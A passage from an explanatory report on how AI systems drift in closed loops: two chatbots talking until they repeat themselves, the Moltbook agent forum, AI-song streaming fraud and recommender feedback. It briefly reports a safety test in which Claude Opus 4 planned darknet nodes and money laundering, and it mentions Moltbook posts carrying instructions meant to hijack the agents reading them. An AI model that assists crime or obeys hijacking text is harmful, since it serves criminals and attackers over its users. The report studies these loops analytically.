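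The persona explanation accounts less easily for models from four developers reaching the same bliss state. Lopez-Sola and colleagues point out that the models they tested are not independent, because they share training data and similar training methods, and some may have learned from the output of others. Transcripts of the bliss state have also been online since 2025, so newer models may have learned it from them. These studies don't directly test either possibility.

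Two chatbots could also get stuck in a loop without agreeing with each other or adopting a persona, because language models tend to continue patterns in the text in front of them. A phrase that appears twice becomes more likely to appear a third time. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, which were trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. They gave the pair no instructions, only an opening sentence from a source such as a novel, a news article or Wikipedia. In 35 of 50 conversations, the models fell into a loop within 25 turns. One conversation that began with train stations at night ended in a list of places the writer liked to go: the local grocery store, the local pharmacy, the local post office.

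This shows that a conversation can get stuck without a trained persona. It is weaker evidence about the effect of long contexts, which people often blame for repetition, because each model saw only the other's latest message, of at most 50 tokens. With so little context, one message that prompts a near-copy of itself can be enough to keep both models repeating it. Ko and Geiping used full conversations and found that the vocabulary shrank as the debates went on, while the similarity in meaning between messages stayed flat or fell, so chatbots can evidently keep making somewhat different points with a narrower range of words.

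The most plausible account combines all three, with repetition and agreement keeping new material out and training determining what is left. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would involve training one base model into two assistants with different personalities and comparing where their conversations end.

### What interrupts the drift

When Anthropic let copies of Opus 4 end their conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They had already discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before reaching the emoji and silence. Much of the bliss state may therefore be what a model writes when a conversation is over but it has to send another message anyway. The Mythos Preview transcripts also suggest this. In one, the copies recognised that they were in a loop. One promised "No more echoes from me" and the other agreed to let that be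 the last word, but they kept exchanging emoji and goodbyes.

A task from outside the conversation helps keep models out of the bliss state. Lopez-Sola and colleagues started three DeepSeek V4 Flash conversations with an arithmetic problem instead of "Hello!" and left the instructions unchanged. None of the three reached the bliss state, whereas all five that started with "Hello!" did. The sample is small, and an arithmetic drill can be repetitive in its own way, but the difference came from changing a single message. Tasks the models set themselves worked less well. In Anthropic's later experiments, some copies began by choosing a small project or question, but this structure faded within a few turns.

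Giving a model a task doesn't always keep the conversation concrete either. In automated safety tests of Opus 4, which gave the model a specific task or role, about 13% of interactions reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one, an automated auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. Opus 4 began by planning darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering for a criminal network, and ended with lines about a "gateless gate".

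Pairing different models changes how a conversation ends more reliably than it keeps the conversation from getting stuck. Ko and Geiping tested 17 pairs and found that the two models' final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model debated a copy of itself. The figure was 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least towards its partners and drew them into commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, but it had only one partner in the results, so this may reflect the pair as much as the model. Maiti and colleagues also used two different models, and most of their conversations still got stuck.

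None of these studies measured what happens when a tool returns a fact or a person sends a message partway through, although these two interventions matter most for decoupling. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) comes close. It followed 18 runs of agents that had persistent memory but no task, and found patterns specific to each model. But the operator interacted with the agents as little as possible to keep the runs free of tasks, so the results don't show how agents would respond to a more active person.

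The missing experiment would be inexpensive. Researchers could let a hundred conversations run until they repeat themselves, insert a news item into a third of them and a human question into another third, and leave the rest alone. They would then count how many messages pass before the interrupted conversations drift back into repetition. If that happens after two messages, a loop would need almost constant human input to stay on a subject, whereas if it takes fifty, an occasional message would be enough.

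### From the laboratory to the open Internet

Unlike chatbots left to talk to each other, most agents on the Internet work on a job somebody gives them, such as booking a hotel or fixing a program, and stop when it ends. They open web pages, run code and get error messages, each of which can bring in something the models didn't write. Results such as a failed test or a fully booked hotel make it harder for a conversation to drift into poems about unity. Web pages are less dependable as outside input, because AI search can return text that a model wrote from its own earlier answers. Operators also pay for every message, which gives them a reason to shut down two agents that keep thanking each other.

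Conversations with people seem to go this way very rarely. Anthropic screened 250,000 transcripts from early testing of an intermediate version of Opus 4 with real users, and the model showed signs of extreme happiness in 1,787 of them. About 70 of those (3.87%) were explorations of consciousness, and not all of these would count as spiritual bliss. The comparison with Anthropic's laboratory conversations isn't quite fair, since people usually get their answer and leave long before the thirtieth turn, but leaving is also a form of human input, and the experiments removed it.

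The laboratory results apply better to groups of agents that run for hours on a vague goal and mostly read one another's messages. The 13% figure comes closest to measuring this case, but it is from a 2025 model whose successors drift in other ways. An agent in such a group could just as easily keep refining a plan for a customer who cancelled last week, much as Grok 4.3 followed its lawsuit, and this would be less conspicuous than spiral emoji.

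A conversation that has drifted can also affect what an agent does next, if the agent keeps the transcript in its context. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions in a survey about its worldview when it started fresh, but declined all of them after one of its 60-message conversations. In other models, answers after a conversation shifted towards the view that truth is relative and nature is conscious. Several models also gave safe responses to harmful requests more often. Outsiders can't tell how common such carry-over is among working agents, because most of their conversations are private, unlike those on public sites such as Moltbook.

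## Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people watch. It opened in late January 2026, and within days tens of thousands of agents were reading one another's posts. If agents on the open Internet tend to form loops in which their output becomes their input, Moltbook is a likely place to see one.

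Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes how the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built the forum. He bought a small computer and installed OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an AI agent on its owner's machine. He named the agent Clawd Clawderberg, in tribute to Meta's chief executive, and described the forum to it. Schlicht and the agent soon had a working prototype.

Agents visit the site without anyone prompting them each time. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a timer that starts the agent at regular intervals to work through a checklist. An owner who installs Moltbook adds an item to that checklist telling the agent to download a file from Moltbook's server and follow the instructions in it. The agent looks at the feed, may comment or write a post, and then stops until the next heartbeat.

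People can influence a post at several points. The owner can describe a personality for the agent in a file called SOUL.md, or message the agent at any time to dictate a topic. Moltbook's files also include suggested topics, such as a task the agent has just helped its owner with. The site's staff can change what every agent does by editing those files.

### Registrations, viral posts and weak checks

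Five days after Schlicht started work, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz then discovered that the site had left its database open. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the data showed only about 17,000 human accounts behind those agents, or one for every 88. The site didn't limit how fast an owner could register agents, so a short program could create thousands. Moltbook claimed roughly 2.8 million agents by the time Meta bought it, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*.

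Most of these agents never did anything. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted about 185,000 active agents behind more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) studied Moltbook's first 40 days and found that almost every owner account on X (formerly Twitter) had exactly one agent. It concluded that there were no bot farms. That conclusion is too strong, because about 71% of those accounts had a default picture and no description, and one person can open many such accounts.

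Moltbook became famous through screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, declaring humanity obsolete and proposing a private language that people couldn't read. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

Some of this was fake. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, found that several of the most popular screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook. The news site 404 Media found that the open database let anyone post as any agent. People used such weaknesses to stage the post about a secret language, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*.

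Moltbook went offline for a few days and made every owner log their agent in again. Later in February it added puzzles meant to keep people out. A puzzle can show that a program submitted a post, but not whether a person told the program what to write.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026) reports that Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's AI research division and Meta did not disclose the price. The site was still running in December 2026.

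### Telling agents from their owners by timing

Li tried to separate what agents posted on their own from what people prompted them to post, using 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents from the launch to 10 February. An agent left alone posts only when its heartbeat wakes it, so its posts should be evenly spaced. An owner who tells it to post something right now disturbs the pattern. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the intervals between an agent's posts:

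CoV = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ average interval.

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. One with intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average but a CoV of 1.3. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced, and treated the rest as ambiguous.

By this measure, 15.3% of agents were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were ambiguous. These percentages cover only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, because fewer posts give too few intervals to judge. The other 82% of agents are unclassified. In a version released five days earlier, Li had put the autonomous share at 26.5%. The revision covers a longer period, and Li explains that some agents that look regular over a few days are irregular over two weeks.

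Part of the reason for the low figure is that the method can misclassify agents that nobody is prompting. An agent doesn't post at every heartbeat. If it posts at each one with probability p, independently of the others, the CoV of its intervals is

CoV = √(1 − p).

An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats has a CoV of 0.71 and is classified as ambiguous. It would have to post at more than three quarters of them to be classified as autonomous.

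The shutdown causes a bigger problem because it can make an autonomous agent count as human-influenced. An agent that posted every four hours for ten days, apart from one gap of 44 hours (Li's figure for the shutdown), would have a CoV of about 1.1 and be classified that way even if nobody had told it to post anything. Li removed intervals shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing this gap in the published method.

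Moltbook also changed the heartbeat from every four hours to every 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's study period. Zerhoudi and colleagues established this from archived copies of Moltbook's files. An agent that posted at every heartbeat for four days under the old schedule and two days under the new one would have a CoV of about 1.2.

Errors in the other direction are also possible, since an owner can write posts by hand and have the agent publish them on a schedule. Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing as a sign of automation. Of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their study, 99 had irregular timing, and the busiest had a median interval of 0.012 seconds between actions. Their figures cover comments as well as posts, so they aren't directly comparable with Li's, but they show that a script running in bursts can look as irregular as a person.

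Li's main evidence for the method comes from the restart. In the first six hours afterward, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li attributes this to owners who were actively running their agents and quickly logged them back in. But the 36.9% appears to come from the earlier version of the study, and the revised figure is 54.8%, which makes the difference considerably smaller.

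Li also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and suggests that agents on a heartbeat came back before their owners because they needed no manual login. This explanation contradicts the first. The dates are also unclear, because Li's timestamps for the shutdown are nearly 68 hours apart rather than 44, and the study counts some comments from 2 February, when the site should have been offline.

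As further evidence, the earlier version reported that agents with irregular timing were more likely to have throwaway owner accounts and to write posts that looked like advertising or assigned tasks. Neither association remained in the revision, which scored the posts more simply. Li, who finished the study in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, warns that errors may remain. The 15.3% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many agents were running on their own.

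### Where the viral stories came from

Li also looked for the origins of six viral themes by finding the first post that contained certain keywords, such as "sentient" or "church of molt". Li then checked the timing of the agent that wrote each post and compared how common each theme was before the shutdown and after the restart.

| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in frequency after the restart |
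|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold |
| "My human", meaning the agent's owner | Unclassified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret language | Unclassified | 1.6-fold |

Li concludes that people probably started the first four. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's files, which used similar wording in their suggested topics. Li reaches no conclusion about the secret language.

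Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this is weak evidence because only four of the first authors could be classified. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The falls in frequency aren't much better evidence, because "my human" fell more than consciousness did, even though Li attributes "my human" to the platform's instructions rather than to owners' prompts.

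The direct tracing by Stewart and others is more convincing because it connects particular posts to particular people. It also resolves the case of the secret language, which Li's method could not.

Consciousness is the least clear of the six. Li argues that the first post on it was too sophisticated for an untrained system, but the agents run on trained language models, which write fluently about error correction and neuroscience. Some of those models also drift towards talk of consciousness when left to talk to each other. Only 1.5% of agents name a model in their profile, but 89% of those name Claude, the model family in which that drift first became well known. A person may well have written the first post, but Li counted 14,783 posts and comments on the theme, and agents could have written at least some of them without human direction.

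### How quickly human influence fades

Li estimated that when a person starts a thread and only agents reply, the person's influence halves with every 0.58 steps down a chain of replies. For threads started by autonomous agents, the starting agent's influence halves every 0.72 steps. Both figures come from just 267 threads that went at least two replies deep.

What Li measured, however, was the average number of words.

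| Thread started by | Opening post | Reply to the post | Reply to that reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-influenced agent | 119 words | 65 words | 16 words |
| Autonomous agent | 67 words | 68 words | 38 words |

Replies are usually shorter than posts on any forum. Whether a reply has 16 words or 65, its length doesn't show whether it is about the subject that a person chose.

The numbers don't follow the exponential curve that a half-life assumes, either. With a half-life of 0.58, the second drop should be about 30% of the first. In the human-influenced threads, the two drops are almost equal, at 54 and 49 words, and in the autonomous threads there is no drop at the first step. The classification by timing affects these results too. Autonomous threads attracted more comments than human-influenced ones in the earlier version, but far fewer in the revision.

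A better test would be to have people start threads with an unusual fact or request and count how many replies still refer to it at each step. Nobody seems to have done this on Moltbook, but there is evidence on the simpler question of whether agents respond at all to what they are commenting on.

### Many comments and little conversation

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments from Moltbook's first three and a half days. Almost every post received a comment, after a median wait of 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. The longest chain of replies had five steps.

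Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of all messages, and seven texts accounted for 16.1%. The most common, with 2,623 copies, began "we are drowning in text", and the second most common promoted a cryptocurrency named after a president. Messages that weren't exact copies had little wording in common, so the copying was mostly word for word. This looks more like scripts repeating fixed text than agents picking up one another's ideas.

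Zerhoudi and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger collection of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and in 91.4% the post's author never took part. By then, most posts (59.6%) received no comments.

They also used a program trained on human debates to classify whether each comment supported, contradicted or rephrased the text it answered. It found none of these relations in 64.6% of comments and classed only 0.01% as disagreement. Agents may argue in ways the program can't detect, but the comments also shared few words with the posts. On average, 3.2% of the distinct words in a post and a comment on it appeared in both. Holtz found an overlap of 4.1% between randomly paired messages. By this crude measure, comments resembled their own posts no more than they would have resembled random ones, though the two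 studies prepared their text differently.

The short wait for a first comment, a median of 55 seconds, is less persuasive evidence that agents weren't reading the posts, though Zerhoudi and colleagues also cite it. A language model can read a post in a second or two, and if 15,000 agents each wake every 30 minutes, about eight wake every second, so one could easily find a new post, read it and comment within 55 seconds.

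Attention was very unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the top tenth of posts received 96.6% of all upvotes. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's first ten days of data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests one script was running all four accounts.

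De Marzo and colleagues point out that human communities show similar patterns, with a few very active members, a few very popular posts, and interest that fades over time. These similarities are real, but such patterns also arise in systems with no social life, as Holtz notes about the network as a whole. They would appear if every agent commented on whatever was at the top of the feed.

### Why the reciprocity figures differ

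Published figures for reciprocity on Moltbook differ by a factor of 18. Reciprocity is the share of response links between agents that run both ways, meaning that if agent A has responded to agent B, B has also responded to A.

| Study | Period | What counts as a link from A to B | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | First two weeks | A comments on a post by B | 1.1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | First 40 days | A interacts with B | 3.3% |
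| Holtz | First 3.5 days | A replies to a post or comment by B | 19.7% |

The most important difference is what counts as a link. Suppose A comments on B's post and B replies. Holtz counts a link in each direction, so the pair is reciprocal. Li counts only the link from A to B, because B hasn't commented on a post by A. Li's figure therefore doesn't count the most ordinary kind of forum conversation as reciprocal.

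Missing data lowers the figures further. If a scrape catches a random half of all links, it misses half of the return links, and measured reciprocity is half its true value. Li's data include only 11.6% of the comments posted in the period, and Zerhoudi and colleagues' main scrape missed some replies deeper in threads. The site had also grown, so two agents were less likely to meet again among the more than 100,000 that came later than among the 6,000 active in the first days.

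Comparisons with people need similar care. Zerhoudi and colleagues give a range of 22% to 60% for human platforms, but the 22% is the share of Twitter users' follows that are mutual, and following someone back takes one click and isn't a conversation. Holtz's 19.7% is the fairest figure for Moltbook's early days. It is below the 30–70% that Holtz cites for some human networks, but the gap is smaller than the one Li's figure gives.

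### What changes an agent's behaviour

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), a University of Maryland study, examines whether Moltbook's agents change through interaction, as people do when they join a forum and gradually pick up its habits. It analyses the wording and meaning of what the agents write, and treats Moltbook as a society with no human users.

That assumption matters a good deal for the answer. If an agent's posts come to resemble those it has read, it may have learned from them. But its owner may also have edited its personality file, or Moltbook may have changed the instructions for every agent at once. Moltbook certainly did change those instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's files and looked at what happened on the site after each change.

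| Date in 2026 | Change to the files | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Heartbeat every 30 minutes, not every four hours | 90.1% of posts get a comment | 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | 32.9 actions per new agent on its first day | 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the general forum | 24,055 such posts a day there | 4,167 |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with a rule against posting just because time has passed | 33,868 posts a day | 17,616 |

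These are simple before-and-after comparisons on a site whose membership was changing daily, so the files may not fully explain each difference. Cryptocurrency's share of the general forum, for instance, fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because other posts became rarer too. Still, new agents' activity fell by 88% after it was capped, which is hard to attribute to anything but the cap.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents carry out the steps in the checklist and ignore advice that appears only in reference documents. On this account, agents didn't return to threads they had started because the checklist had no step for it.

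The March checklist made replying to comments on an agent's own posts the first priority. Post authors took part in 13.1% of threads before the change and 12.7% after it. The data cover only four days of the new checklist, so an effect may have come later. The evidence so far shows that the files controlled how much agents posted, but not that they could make agents converse.

*The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites some evidence that agents do respond to the site itself. In the research it summarises, agents drifted from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of their training data, and shifted their content towards whatever was attracting upvotes. The second effect would be a closed loop, with agents' votes shaping later posts. It was probably weak, because the votes gave agents so little to learn from. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, more than half of posts and 97.3% of comments had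 no upvotes, and a post's length and whether it contained a link made almost no difference to whether it was upvoted.

### Simulated social networks

Agents have behaved more sociably in simulations. In a 2023 experiment that Zerhoudi and colleagues discuss, 25 agents in a simulated town organised events and formed relationships. The experimenters had given them memories, goals and a social setting. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, agents on Moltbook had no goals of their own and no memory that lasted from one session to the next. Without lasting memory, an agent is unlikely to be changed by its past conversations.

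*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a social network of about 500 chatbots with human-like personas. The chatbots could post, repost and follow one another, and no algorithm ranked posts for engagement. The network still split into partisan groups, a small elite got most of the attention, and posts from the most polarised chatbots spread furthest.

On Moltbook, attention is concentrated, as it was among Larooij and Törnberg's chatbots, but the agents have not formed similar groups. Of the forums with more than a handful of posts, 92.5% covered nearly every topic, and the travel forum contained nothing about travel. The difference is probably due to how the two were set up. Larooij and Törnberg gave their chatbots political identities and a reason to follow like-minded accounts, whereas most agents on Moltbook described themselves as AI assistants, and Moltbook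 at first advised them, in its files, to follow others only rarely.

The simulation also shows that an environment can resemble human society without being coupled to it. Its chatbots formed partisan groups because their personas and training data came from people, but they would not respond if real voters later changed their minds.

### A weak loop with people around it

Moltbook looks more like a very large number of agents talking past one another than a conversation drifting away from reality. Agents read the feed, but most of what they wrote received no answer, and many answers had no visible connection to what came before. However, some posts contained instructions meant to take control of the agents that read them. A study cited by Li found such instructions in 2.6% of content.

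People were involved almost everywhere. They wrote the personality files, edited the checklist, staged some of the drama and decided when to stop. Of the agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had been silent for more than two days when Zerhoudi and colleagues' data ended, presumably in many cases because their owners had lost interest. Even the spam was meant to make people money. Automated commands to create cryptocurrency tokens made up 64.1% of posts in the general forum, which held 63.4% of all posts, so these commands accounted for about 41% of everything posted on Moltbook.

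These are real ties to what people want, but they carry little information about the rest of the world. Of 971,325 links agents shared, 290 led to Wikipedia and 1,439 to arXiv, a site for scientific papers. Nearly half led to clawhub.ai, which Zerhoudi and colleagues count as part of the platform's infrastructure. Personas added less variety than one might expect, since 62% of agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology and their profiles had almost nothing in common with their owners'. If a museum changed its closing day, an agent whose owner had just tried to visit might mention it, but hardly any other agent would pass it on.

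So Moltbook isn't a good example of a decoupled environment, but it doesn't show that agents can't produce one. Most of the evidence on how its agents talked comes from its first six weeks. The agents ran on the models of that time, with little memory, no shared work and a checklist that for a month didn't include answering replies. Agents with better memories and a reason to cooperate might respond to one another far more, as the simulated townspeople did. Errors and invented stories could then spread further than they did on Moltbook.

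Whether it would also decouple the loop from human reality depends on what the agents are there to do. *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that buying Moltbook "opens up new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". An agent that visits a forum to arrange a delivery brings new information about what its owner wants and by when. Moltbook originally gave agents no such task and instructed them only to "be the friend who shows up".

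## Machine-made songs and videos, and who plays them

Music streaming services pay a fraction of a cent for every play, whereas upvotes on Moltbook earn an agent nothing. The payments give anyone with enough bots a reason to commit fraud by having them play machine-made songs. People still do most of the watching on video feeds, but a recommender chooses what they see and learns from their reactions. Machine-made videos are therefore connected to people through both money and attention, while money is the only connection in streaming fraud.

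### How bots earn royalties

*United States of America v. Michael Smith*, the US Department of Justice's indictment in a large fraud case, describes how streaming services usually pay royalties. A service pays a percentage of its revenue into one pool for songwriters and another for performers and record companies. Rights holders then receive money from each pool in proportion to their share of plays, rather than a set price per play. Bots add little to the pools beyond their subscription fees, so most of the royalties from their plays would otherwise have gone to other musicians.

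Suppose H people each play h songs a day, B bot accounts each play b songs a day, and every account pays the same fee. If the service passes on a share r of its revenue, each bot account earns

r(H + B)b/(hH + bB)

times its own fee. The table uses invented values for people (30 songs a day) and for the service (70% passed on). The bots play 636 songs a day, a figure from the Smith case.

| Bot accounts per 100 people | Bots' share of plays | Fall in other musicians' income | Royalties per bot account |
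|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 12.4 fees |
| 10 | 68% | 65% | 5.2 fees |
| 100 | 95% | 91% | 1.3 fees |
| 218 | 98% | 93% | 1.0 fee |

The scheme needs human subscribers, because if every account were a bot, each would get back only 70% of its fee. But in this example the fraud stays profitable until bots make up 98% of plays, so payment alone ties the system to people only very loosely. This is because services pool subscribers' fees. If each subscriber's fee went only to the musicians that subscriber played, no bot could earn back more than it paid.

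### The Michael Smith case

Smith, a musician from North Carolina, began using bots in 2017. That October he emailed himself an estimate of what they could earn, which the indictment reproduces. He had 52 cloud computing accounts, each running 20 bot accounts, or 1,040 in all. Each bot could play about 636 songs a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes around the clock. At half a cent per play, the total of 661,440 plays a day would earn $1,207,128 a year. Each bot account would earn about $95 a month, far more than a subscription costs. Smith mostly bought family plans because they were the cheapest.

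At times Smith had as many as 10,000 active accounts. He paid people abroad to type in the sign-up details, and told one helper to make up names and addresses but keep them the same within each "family".

Smith turned to AI because his bots needed more songs to play. "I can't run the bots without content," he wrote in 2019. Fraud checks look for songs with implausible play counts, and 661,440 daily plays would stand out on a small catalogue. Across 10,000 songs, each would get only about 66 plays a day. Smith first tried a music publicist's catalogue, then tried selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. In 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company, which later agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month in return for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater.

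The songs arrived as files with random names, and Smith gave them randomly generated titles and artists, such as the title "Zygotic Washstands" and the artist name "Calorie Event". The supplier described the product in an email as "instant music", and wrote in 2020 that song quality was 10 to 20 times better. According to the indictment, the better songs made the services less likely to detect the scheme. So the pressure to improve the music came from fraud detection, not from listeners.

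This catalogue was decoupled from human wants by the definition used here, because a change in subscribers' tastes would have given Smith no reason to order different songs. The loop was financial. Between about 2020 and 2023, he put $1.3 million of royalties into debit cards that could pay for more bot accounts, whose plays brought in more royalties. The only outside inputs were other people's subscription money and the services' fraud rules, which determined how many songs he needed.

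WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that Michael Smith's bots played songs 80.9 million times in a single month of 2023. About 4,200 accounts could produce that many plays at 636 songs a day each. Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) compares this with 9.3 million plays for Taylor Swift's entire catalogue in the same month. The comparison overstates the bots' lead because both figures cover only family plans on YouTube Music, where Smith concentrated his bots, while Swift's listeners use every kind of account.

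Several companies raised suspicions about Smith long before 2023. In March 2018, a distributor, one of the firms that place music on streaming services, warned him that one song's plays looked like abuse. In October it said it planned to remove all his releases. In March 2019, a streaming service told another distributor that it believed he was committing fraud. Smith denied the accusations each time. Novaknown reports that the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects some of the royalties owed to American songwriters, withheld payments, but that he kept receiving other royalties.

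Federal prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported his boast of having generated over four billion plays and $12 million, while the indictment alleged more than $10 million. Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Curcio (2026), in *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case*. This last sum is the most reliable of the three because both sides accepted it. On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, though prosecutors had wanted nearly four years (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, calls Smith's conviction the first of a streaming fraudster in the United States.

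Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had hardly affected any individual artist. The arithmetic makes that plausible. If fake plays make up 1% of the total, a songwriter who earns $2,000 a year loses about $20. The losses were still real in total, but no single victim would have noticed much, which helps explain why the fraud could last seven years. The case also shows that human musicians can lose income without losing listeners, since people who used these services went on hearing the songs they had chosen.

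### Uploads, plays and listeners on Deezer

The French streaming service Deezer reports receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Yet these tracks account for only 1–3% of plays, and up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025.

These figures imply that out of every 1,000 plays on Deezer, 10 to 30 are of AI tracks, and perhaps 1.5 to 4.5 of those plays are by people. This estimate is rough because it applies the highest fraud rate for 2025 to a share of plays reported in October 2026. Someone who looked only at uploads would overestimate the human audience for AI music by a factor of a hundred or more, though this compares a day's uploads with plays of a catalogue that goes back decades, and most new songs by people probably get few plays too.

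Deezer has helped to keep that audience small by excluding AI tracks from its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. The 1–3% therefore shows how much people and bots play such tracks when the service doesn't promote them. The figure might be much higher on a service that recommended them freely.

The evidence supports the claim that fraud accounts for most plays of AI tracks, but not Wendel's conclusion that fraud is the main purpose of uploading them. A few operators like Smith could generate nearly all the plays while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that nobody hears. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told Michigan Public (2025) that the company had wondered whether it was seeing a new musical scene or a change in young people's tastes, but had found neither and considered much of the material spam.

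Deezer has a commercial interest in these numbers because it licenses its detector to other companies. Michigan Public reports that the detector could recognise only songs from certain tools and that people could get around it. Deezer says the detector has since become better at recognising music from tools it wasn't trained on. Deezer counts only fully AI-generated tracks, so its figures would leave out a person's song with a synthetic singer.

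Deezer reports detecting more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Its published daily rates rose from nearly 30,000 in August 2025 to nearly 90,000 in October 2026, and even a generous reading gives only about 34 million new tracks by the end of August 2026. The larger total probably includes tracks that were already in the catalogue when Deezer began scanning it.

The daily figures also allow a rough check on whether AI tracks are displacing other uploads. Dividing the number of AI tracks by their share of uploads gives the total, and subtracting the AI tracks leaves the rest. The November figures come from Deezer (2025), the January ones from Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, and the April ones from Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*.

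| Date | AI tracks a day | AI share of uploads | Implied other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |

AI uploads rose by half in five months while other uploads stayed about level. So far, this is mild evidence against the idea that musicians are giving up. But five months is a short time, and the "other" uploads include any AI music that the detector missed, which could hide a fall in human work.

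Wendel cites a study by CISAC, an international body of royalty-collecting societies, that forecasts nearly 25% of creators' revenue, or up to €4 billion a year, will be at risk from AI by 2028. CISAC has a stake in the result, as does Deezer, which took part in the study. AI tracks currently get too small a share of plays on Deezer to earn anything close to a quarter of its royalties.

### Labels, exclusion and non-payment

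One of Deezer's three measures against AI tracks and fake plays is to label albums that contain fully AI-generated music. It has labelled more than 14 million albums since June 2025. The labels inform people who are choosing what to play, but they have no effect on bots.

Excluding AI tracks from recommendations makes listeners less likely to come across them by accident. It wouldn't have hindered Smith, since his bots didn't need recommendations to find his songs. But without it, a bot operator could use fake plays to push a song up the rankings until the service began recommending it to people, leading to real plays.

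Deezer leaves detected fake plays out of its royalty calculations, whoever made the song, which removes the reason for the fraud. It doesn't withhold payment from AI tracks as such, and Wendel writes that any decision to remove them or stop paying for them would need careful thought. For preventing fraud, it seems right to base payment on whether a person is listening rather than on who made the song. A person who wants to hear an AI-made song brings a human preference into the system, which a bot doesn't do even when it plays a human-made song.

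Deezer also plans, by the end of 2026, to offer a switch that removes AI tracks and the artists credited with them from a user's search results. The switch would show what people want much more clearly than play counts do, because a listener has to turn it on deliberately.

All of this depends on detection, which fraudsters can study. When Smith learned that too many plays on one song attracted attention, he ordered more songs. A fraudster who learns which tools Deezer recognises could switch to another.

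### How a feed's preference can compound

A short-video feed's recommender uses what a viewer and similar viewers have watched to predict what that viewer will watch next. The new views then become data for the next prediction, whether or not the videos are AI-made. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) simulated this process over time and found that a bias towards popular items grew, users' tastes became more alike in the data, and the effect was generally stronger for users in a minority group.

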